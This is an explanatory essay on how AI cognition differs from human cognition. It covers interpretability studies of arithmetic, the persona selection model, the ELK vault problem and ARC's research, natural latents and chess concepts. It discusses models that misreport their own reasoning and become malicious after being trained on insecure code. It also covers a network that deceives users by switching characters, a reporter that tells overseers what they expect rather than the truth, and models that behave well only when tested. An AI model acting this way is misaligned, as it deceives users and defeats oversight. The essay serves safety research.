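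They trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those answers but failed on other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method from its weights and activity:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. For the number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and the network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
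2. It combines the sines and cosines for a and b to get those for a + b. It does this with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The result is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total.

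A single value of k would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 20 with k = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, the total is 5 for 7 and about 1.4 for 15. Each value of k produces a wave across the possible answers, and all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

To test this account, the researchers removed the five waves from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance. These results are strong evidence that the researchers had found the method the network uses, rather than a pattern that happened to fit.

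People do not add this way, but mathematicians have known every step for centuries, so the method is strange mainly because a network uses it for addition. Other networks use related methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found waves and the same identities in a network that answers with images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to a quite different mechanism for the same sums.

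A follow-up on multiplication, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), shows how easily an observer can mistake an unfamiliar method for an unintelligible one. Earlier researchers had looked for waves in networks that multiply on a clock face, and found a confusing mixture of all frequencies. According to the paper, they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The right tool shows only a few clear frequencies, because the network turns multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. People used the same trick for centuries to multiply with tables of logarithms.

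All these networks learned a narrow task from scratch, with no human text. They show that training can produce methods people would not think of using, but not that language models learn such methods.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku performs several simple tasks, including 36 + 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to something recognizable, and traced how some features influence others.

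The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had worked out a sum, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. They think it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and separately developed its own way of getting sums right during training.

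The method mixes familiar and unfamiliar parts. Many people also know the one-digit addition table by heart, and shoppers estimate totals. Psychologists have long known that people are also unreliable about their own thinking. The exact path is more general than the phrase "memorized table" suggests. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model had to work out the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account implied.

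From their knowledge of how people add, the model's overseers could therefore rightly expect it to answer 95. But they would have been wrong to expect, from its fluent and plausible explanation, that it would make the same mistakes as someone who forgets to carry the one.

### Easy for people, hard for models

A person who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one in the same field, and examiners rely on this when choosing questions. This is often not true of language models. In 2025, Alek Safar gave 11 models and five people 720 questions about 180 specially made analog clocks. People got 89.1% right and the best model got 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Researchers at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid divide the task into finding the hands, judging where they point, and turning that into a time (IPTC, 2026). A mistake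 at any step makes the answer wrong.

By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read clocks correctly about half the time and a Claude model did so 8.9% of the time, according to figures the blog halfbuilt takes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By then, the leading models had scored above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written to challenge human experts.

Models from around the end of 2025 also did badly on BabyVision, which tests skills such as following a line through a maze or counting partly hidden blocks. Adults averaged 94.1, while the best model scored 49.7. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the models scored below the average three-year-old in a comparison with 80 children. People learn many of these skills as infants and rarely write about them, which may be why text is a poor way to learn them.

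Gaps between human and AI performance can close quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, came out in March 2026. People can solve all of the games. That spring, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

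ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The organizers had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even if it solved the games. The model kept notes in its own compressed shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one colored part, but a reader who knows the game can follow them.

Other well-known examples are out of date for the best models. Earlier chatbots would say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or miscount the r's in "strawberry". Models that reason in writing before they answer now usually get both right. Weaker systems can still be very uneven. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested in October 2026 scored 94.5% on the oldest ARC-AGI test and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. An example of something AI cannot do needs a date and a model name. The clock and BabyVision scores above predate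 GPT-6.

### The case for human-like AI

These differences are mostly in ability and method. An overseer also wants to know what a model will try to do, and in that respect training on human writing may have made models much more like people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue this in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, and they acknowledge that many others had the idea before them.

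The researchers' argument starts from pre-training. To predict the next line of a story in which two colleagues compete for a job, a network has to represent what each of them wants and believes. After training on enough text, it can simulate a huge range of people and fictional characters, which the researchers call personas. Post-training, the later training that turns the network into an assistant, then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this view, chatbot users are mostly dealing with a character and can predict its behavior by asking what such a character would do.

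The best evidence comes from training that has surprisingly wide effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Nothing in the code mentions harming people, but someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training requests explicitly asked for the same insecure code, in which case writing it implied nothing bad about the writer.

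Researchers have also found representations of these characters inside the networks. In one model that had gone wrong this way, a "toxic persona" feature strongly controlled the misconduct and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much they behave like an assistant. This direction already existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

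Models also describe themselves in humanlike ways. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a small shop told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* concedes that the company trains Claude to be warm and conversational, which explains some of this, but nobody trained the model to say it was wearing a blazer. Google's Gemini models have expressed distress over difficult programming tasks, which seems more likely to hurt their work than to help it.

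Some AI behavior is harder to explain as the portrayal of a human-like character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then said yes and apologized for the confusion. Near-gibberish can make a model obey requests it would otherwise refuse, although no human character would find such text persuasive. Marks and colleagues answer that the network is still portraying the Assistant, but badly, like an author who gives a character a false belief by mistake. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, because human-like behavior counts in its favor and strange behavior can be explained as a poor portrayal.

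### Whether the character lasts

Even if the Assistant is human-like, something else in the network could be steering it. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant for as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the network would be like an operating system, running the Assistant character without having any aims of its own.

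An intermediate possibility is a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying, so an overseer who looked for signs of a lying character would find none.

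Pachocki objects that a good character may not survive further training. A model whose thoughts seem well-intentioned can, if trained hard enough to achieve very difficult goals, learn to adjust those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goals. Pachocki believes this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. He adds that because AI comes from a different process than human intelligence, people cannot assume it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would.

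Marks and colleagues accept part of this. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned to pursue winning with no human examples, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior that isn't based on human characters. They expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such behavior more chances to appear, particularly if companies train models for work unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly. But they argue that training tends to reuse what a network has already learned. If a network can simulate thousands of goal-directed people, training can easily turn it into a goal-directed assistant, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

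### Whether a machine has beliefs

The dispute over characters depends partly on what it means to say that a system wants or believes something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs in the ordinary sense, whatever it is made of, if people can predict its behavior reliably and richly by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this approach the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a thing's behavior from its physics or from what its designer built it to do. Someone playing a chess computer takes the intentional stance when they expect the machine to protect its queen.

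This lets an overseer speak of a model's beliefs without first settling whether it is conscious. It leaves open whether those beliefs belong to the network or to the character. Shanahan and two colleagues took up that question in a 2023 paper, which Marks and colleagues list among the forerunners of their own work. Shanahan and his colleagues recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. A person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot can name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well.

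The comparison with role-play is a reason not to take what a chatbot says about itself at face value, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system that can send emails or spend money may do real damage while playing a character who fears death.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry about the opposite mistake, judging machines by human standards without a good reason. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. Psychologists know that an anxious student may fail a test despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf say AI researchers readily suspect that a model's success is shallow, but rarely ask whether a model that fails has the competence to succeed.

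Researchers found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in complicated nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the task. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Computing time can matter as much. One experimental model could repeat its internal processing before answering. It got a question about glow sticks and jars wrong after a few repetitions and right after more.

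A network may also contain the right method and still give wrong answers. In the clock-face experiment, Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the wave method before its sudden improvement on new pairs, and did well on them only after training had removed the answers it had memorized. Before then, a tester who looked only at its answers would have wrongly concluded that it had learned nothing general.

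Millière and Rathkopf call dismissing a method because humans do not use it "mechanistic chauvinism". A general method for addition counts as competence however odd it is, but a lookup table of sums does not, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Evaluators can also hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this tendency, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Even people got about one question in nine wrong in the clock-reading test.

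Millière and Rathkopf accept that research must begin with human thought, because it is the only undisputed example of thinking in language. But they treat human abilities as a template for the search that later findings can revise, not as a fixed standard. Their position is persuasive about what a model can do. It is less helpful for predicting what a model will do, since an ability that an overseer finds may serve any goal.

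### What an overseer should guess

An overseer who expects a mind very unlike a human one, as Yudkowsky's map allows, should assume very little. Friendly conversation would be weak evidence of friendly aims, and each new kind of task would need its own tests. If the persona selection model is right, the overseer can reason more like a parent or employer. An AI that tells small lies to please users would be more likely to tell large ones, and the overseer would watch for familiar motives such as resentment and ambition. If a simple mechanism chooses which character the AI plays, the best clue to its effect is what training rewarded, such as keeping users talking.

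Millière and Rathkopf's argument matters most when an overseer wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. If the model fails a test, that is reassuring only if it had suitable instructions, enough time and the right tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A tester who used only the first setup would have seriously underestimated the model's ability.

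Some results are consistent with both views. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. The model continued it with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning plan 1% of the time. Across many such texts, the same network before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The network might have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences might be influencing text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing.

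Training experiments are more informative because the views predict different results. If characters explain how a model extends its training to new situations, the effect of a training example should depend on what kind of person it suggests would behave that way, as it did with the insecure code. If reward matters more, the model should drift towards whatever scores well, even when the examples suggest a good character.

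Measurements inside networks can help too. In one study, fewer than 1% of a model's features were new after post-training, which suggests that the model mostly reused what it had learned from human text. But methods that look for recognizable features may miss the least human ones. To find out whether the Assistant character weakens as Pachocki fears, researchers could repeat these measurements at several points during a long run of reinforcement learning and test how well the Assistant's traits predict its behavior. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the character weakening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

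## Translating an AI's concepts into human concepts

People give instructions in terms of objects, other people and purposes, but an AI may describe the world in different terms. A mind's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. When an AI's ontology does not match that of humans, even a willing AI needs what people want translated into its concepts, and overseers need what the AI knows translated into theirs.

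Suppose a museum tells an AI to keep a one-carat diamond in a vault, and the AI's model of the world contains only atoms and their positions. Nothing in the model corresponds to the word "diamond". The museum could define the diamond as a list of its roughly 10²² carbon atoms, but by that definition the diamond would cease to exist as soon as one atom rubbed off. If the museum asks for carbon atoms in a diamond's crystal pattern, the AI could swap the stone for a synthetic diamond of the same size. The museum wants the stone that a certain queen once wore, and no description of where the atoms are today captures that history.

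Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use physical mismatches like this one as simplified examples in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, but they expect real ones to be less tidy. For example, an AI might predict a society's future using principles that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. They worry most about an AI whose thinking has no parts that a person would recognize as concepts.

### The guarded vault

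Christiano and colleagues wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit seeking alignment methods that would work even in the worst case. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component, the predictor, takes the vault camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. People judge the video because many of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

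Some sequences of actions end with the diamond stolen while the video still appears to show it. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal activity. This is latent knowledge, something an AI system has worked out but does not report. More cameras would help, but people would then have to install sensors faster than their own AI finds ways around them.

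Christiano and colleagues prefer to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know, so they use situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened. A reporter could pass this training in either of two ways. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer. The two differ only when people would be wrong:

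| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief swaps it undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

Undetectable swaps are useless as training examples because people would label them wrongly. Both reporters get perfect scores on the remaining examples, so people can't tell from the scores which one the training has produced. Mistakes in the human labels favor the human simulator. Suppose a trick fools people into mislabeling 100 of 10,000 examples. The human simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99%.

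Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator anyway, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they want a method that cannot fail, so they play a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible, though not necessarily likely, AI on which it would go wrong. A counterexample shows that nobody can yet rule out failure, not that the method would fail on real systems.

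### Two remedies and how they fail

One remedy is to teach people more, so they can label harder cases correctly. AI assistants could run experiments, explain the results and point out tricks that people would miss. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and that methods such as debate, in which people judge AI answers by hearing arguments about them, work well.

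The breaker replies that the algorithm that trains networks may acquire some knowledge with far less computing power than science needs. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one to explain why a given protein folds as it does. The vault's AI might then corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors that the assistants could not explain with the same amount of computing power. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human would get every training example right but still miss that attack.

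Another remedy is to penalize complicated reporters. A direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator, because it needs only something like a dictionary, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world.

Whether the penalty favors the honest reporter depends on the size of the predictor. As the predictor grows, the human simulator stays equally complicated, but the honest reporter's dictionary gets longer. To say how many people are in a room, a translator might have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid bodies. As a made-up example, if a simulator takes 1,000 pages to write down and a dictionary takes 200 pages for a small predictor and 5,000 for a large one, the penalty favors the honest reporter only when the predictor is small.

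Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computing time. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the human simulator must work out what a human would conclude each time. They could not rule out that, on a set of sufficiently hard questions, answering honestly would take less computing time than simulating a human.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal that uses another difference between human simulators and direct translators. When the camera shows a diamond, a human simulator always answers yes, but a direct translator sometimes answers no, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers by randomly picking one of the many situations that fit the video and describing it.

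### What ARC has achieved since

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least understand why it is so difficult. Five years later, ARC has no method that reliably produces the direct translator. It has largely stopped trying to translate a network's knowledge into human terms and is looking for explanations a computer can use, even if no person can read them.

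Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how an explanation of a model could help estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone running the model on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, a computer can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸.

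ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, an algorithm given the network's weights and a suitable explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random trial runs that take the same computing time. The algorithm must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because an estimate based on that assumption would be wrong for a model that behaves well only during tests.

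Researchers have made some progress on the conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) proves a result for a simple type of network with many units in each layer and random weights, and confirms it in experiments. Its method starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes them. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes experiments in which methods that use a network's internals estimated the frequency of rare outputs better than simple sampling did.

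Networks with random weights have not learned anything, so they contain no hidden knowledge. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs to detect what training has added and turn it into an explanation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the idea closest to the original vault problem. Usually the predicted video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a computer had an explanation of how the predictor usually arrives at that video, it could raise an alarm whenever the predictor arrived at the same video in some other way, and nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. But *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has made it a lower priority.

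Another difficulty, described in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that a search for explanations has to account for a model's secret plans, even if they don't affect its performance in training, without wasting effort on countless other things that don't affect it either. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organization has much clearer answers to such questions than it had a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones. In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's new executive director gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI that is superhuman in most fields makes its researchers' work obsolete.

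### Natural latents

Translation would be easier if different minds formed much the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Babies could not do this if they had to consider every conceivable meaning, so they must already divide up the world much as adults do. Neural networks also contain many features that people can recognize. Wentworth and Lorell ask under what conditions such agreement is guaranteed.

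They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, something the agent does not observe directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
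- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any sizable portion of the gas gives nearly the same temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one portion by observing those in a distant portion.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, its value follows from the value of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore follow from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

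An example with cards shows how the proof works. Someone tosses a coin to choose red or blue and prints two cards in that color, each with its own random digit from 0 to 9. Alice's concept is the color. It satisfies redundancy because either card shows it, and mediation because the digits are independent. Bob's concept is a code number, which equals the first card's digit if the cards are red and that digit plus 10 if they are blue. Alice can translate this odd concept into colors, since any number below 10 means red and any other number means blue.

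Whatever concept Bob uses, its value must determine the color of the cards. Suppose that, given some value of the concept, the cards are red with probability p and blue with probability 1 − p. By mediation, the first card would then be red and the second blue with probability p(1 − p). But the cards always match, so this probability is zero, and p must be 0 or 1.

The theorem still roughly holds when its conditions are only roughly met. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting which side came up more often in each. The two batches usually have the same majority, so the second leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. They calculate from this that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

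The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and if Bob's latent fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. Natural latents do not always exist, and nobody has shown that concepts such as harm or consent are among them. Even when one exists, the theorem guarantees only that a translation is possible. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

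The reporter in the vault example has that task, but the redundancy condition fails in the case that matters most, when a fake looks the same as the real diamond on camera. No part of the video is then enough to tell which one is there. Whether the diamond is real could be a natural latent over other observations, such as a hardness test and an X-ray, but people would have to make those observations and trust them.

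Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, has similar aims. It starts from the question of how to store information. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with storing everything in as little space as possible. A file compressed this way is useless until someone unpacks it. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that condensation also saves space, but sorts the information so that a typical question requires only a small part of it. An encyclopedia does this by giving each subject its own article.

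On this view, a concept is a packet of information worth storing separately because it helps answer many questions. *A summary of condensation* addresses the worry that any division of information into such packets is arbitrary and depends on who makes it. There is some reason to expect two minds that face similar questions to form similar packets. An AI that has to answer very different questions than people do, such as which of a billion advertisements to show next, might divide the same facts differently.

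### Whether networks converge

Experiments can test whether separately trained networks arrive at similar representations. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes it, the hypothesis is that images and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, and that as different kinds of networks grow and improve, they come to represent that reality in the same way.

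One test compares how a vision network represents photographs with how a language model represents their captions. Each network turns each item into a list of numbers. For each photograph, researchers find the ten other photographs with the most similar numbers, then find the ten captions most similar to its caption, and count how many of those captions belong to the ten photographs. With 1,001 captioned photographs, two unrelated networks would share 1% of these neighbors by chance. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had more overlap with vision networks.

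*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can look alike for reasons unrelated to what they represent. Some similarity measures give higher scores simply because the networks use longer lists of numbers to represent each input. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

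To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the comparison many times. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the data disappeared. Networks still placed the same items close together, but at different distances. For example, two networks might both place a wolf nearer to a dog than to a teapot, but differ in how much nearer.

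*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better models are more alike only when similarity is measured by shared neighbors, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures giving conflicting results differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between neighbors and overall arrangement is hard to interpret.

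*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity appears both when a network sees a horse and when it sees a cow on a dark night, the pattern might mean "horse", with occasional mistakes, or it might mean "horse or dimly lit cow". Correlations between two networks' activity cannot show which meaning is right, because both networks might share the same odd category.

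Shared neighbors are evidence that networks pick up some of the same structure, but weak evidence that an AI's concept of safety matches a human one. Most of these networks learned from photographs people took and texts people wrote, so some of their agreement may come from human choices about what to record.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero avoids this last difficulty because it learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This supports the hope that different minds facing the same problem find some of the same concepts.

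But human concepts may become less useful to a network as its thinking becomes more advanced. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers might still contain those concepts in a form the researchers' method cannot detect.

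### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. A concept is another list, v, and the product v·z (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how strongly the position shows the concept. The search had four steps:

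1. The researchers took positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Concepts that a program learns late are more likely to be complicated.
2. In each position they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a v that gave the chosen moves a higher product than the rejected ones throughout, with as many zeros in v as possible to keep the concept simple.
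3. They checked that the concept was teachable. An early version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than a fifth of the time, practiced on positions that illustrate the concept. It then had to do better on new examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked that the concept was new by trying to reconstruct v from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

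Only about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates pass both checks. Schut and colleagues then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

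| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but a total of 16 puzzles fits both the stated gain of 6 percentage points and the plan of four puzzles per concept. Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

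In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around the opponent's king, so several moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

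The results are promising, but the test was very small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the 13 concepts are treated as independent, the rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence for a real gain is moderate.

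The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. They also suggest that the players might have learned more with more time or the chance to play out their own ideas against AlphaZero.

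The grandmasters learned the concepts without verbal definitions, which the researchers had trouble giving. The researchers describe one concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. An overseer might likewise learn to recognize what an AI is doing without being able to write a rule about it. But chess makes this kind of teaching unusually easy, because a program can supply any number of examples and people can see who wins.

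### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the researchers in the chess study, has also proposed giving machine concepts new names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar words encourage people to see familiar concepts. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would remind researchers that the network's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered.

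A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Their method adds a made-up word and adjusts only that word's numbers until prompts containing it produce the intended kind of answer. They trained words for human ideas, such as the length of an answer, and one for the model's own idea of a good answer. People can combine these words with ordinary language.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough, even if a long description can express any concept. People could manage without the word "house" by describing one every time, but they would find it hard to build on the idea and talk about houseboats or courthouses. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve. The gap seemed to shrink while models were catching up with people, but models that surpass people will acquire concepts for things people cannot do.

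*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment with this method, in which researchers trained a made-up word on very short, one-sentence answers and then asked the model, Google's Gemma, for synonyms. Gemma suggested "lack", among others, which looked like a mistake. But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with little more than a few ingredients. "Lack" also made Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, unusually brief.

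The researchers test a description by putting it into a prompt and checking whether it has the same effect as the made-up word. "Lack" passes this test, yet it would mislead anyone who read it as an explanation. A description can therefore work on the model without helping people understand the model. The researchers also do not know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

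### Limits in principle

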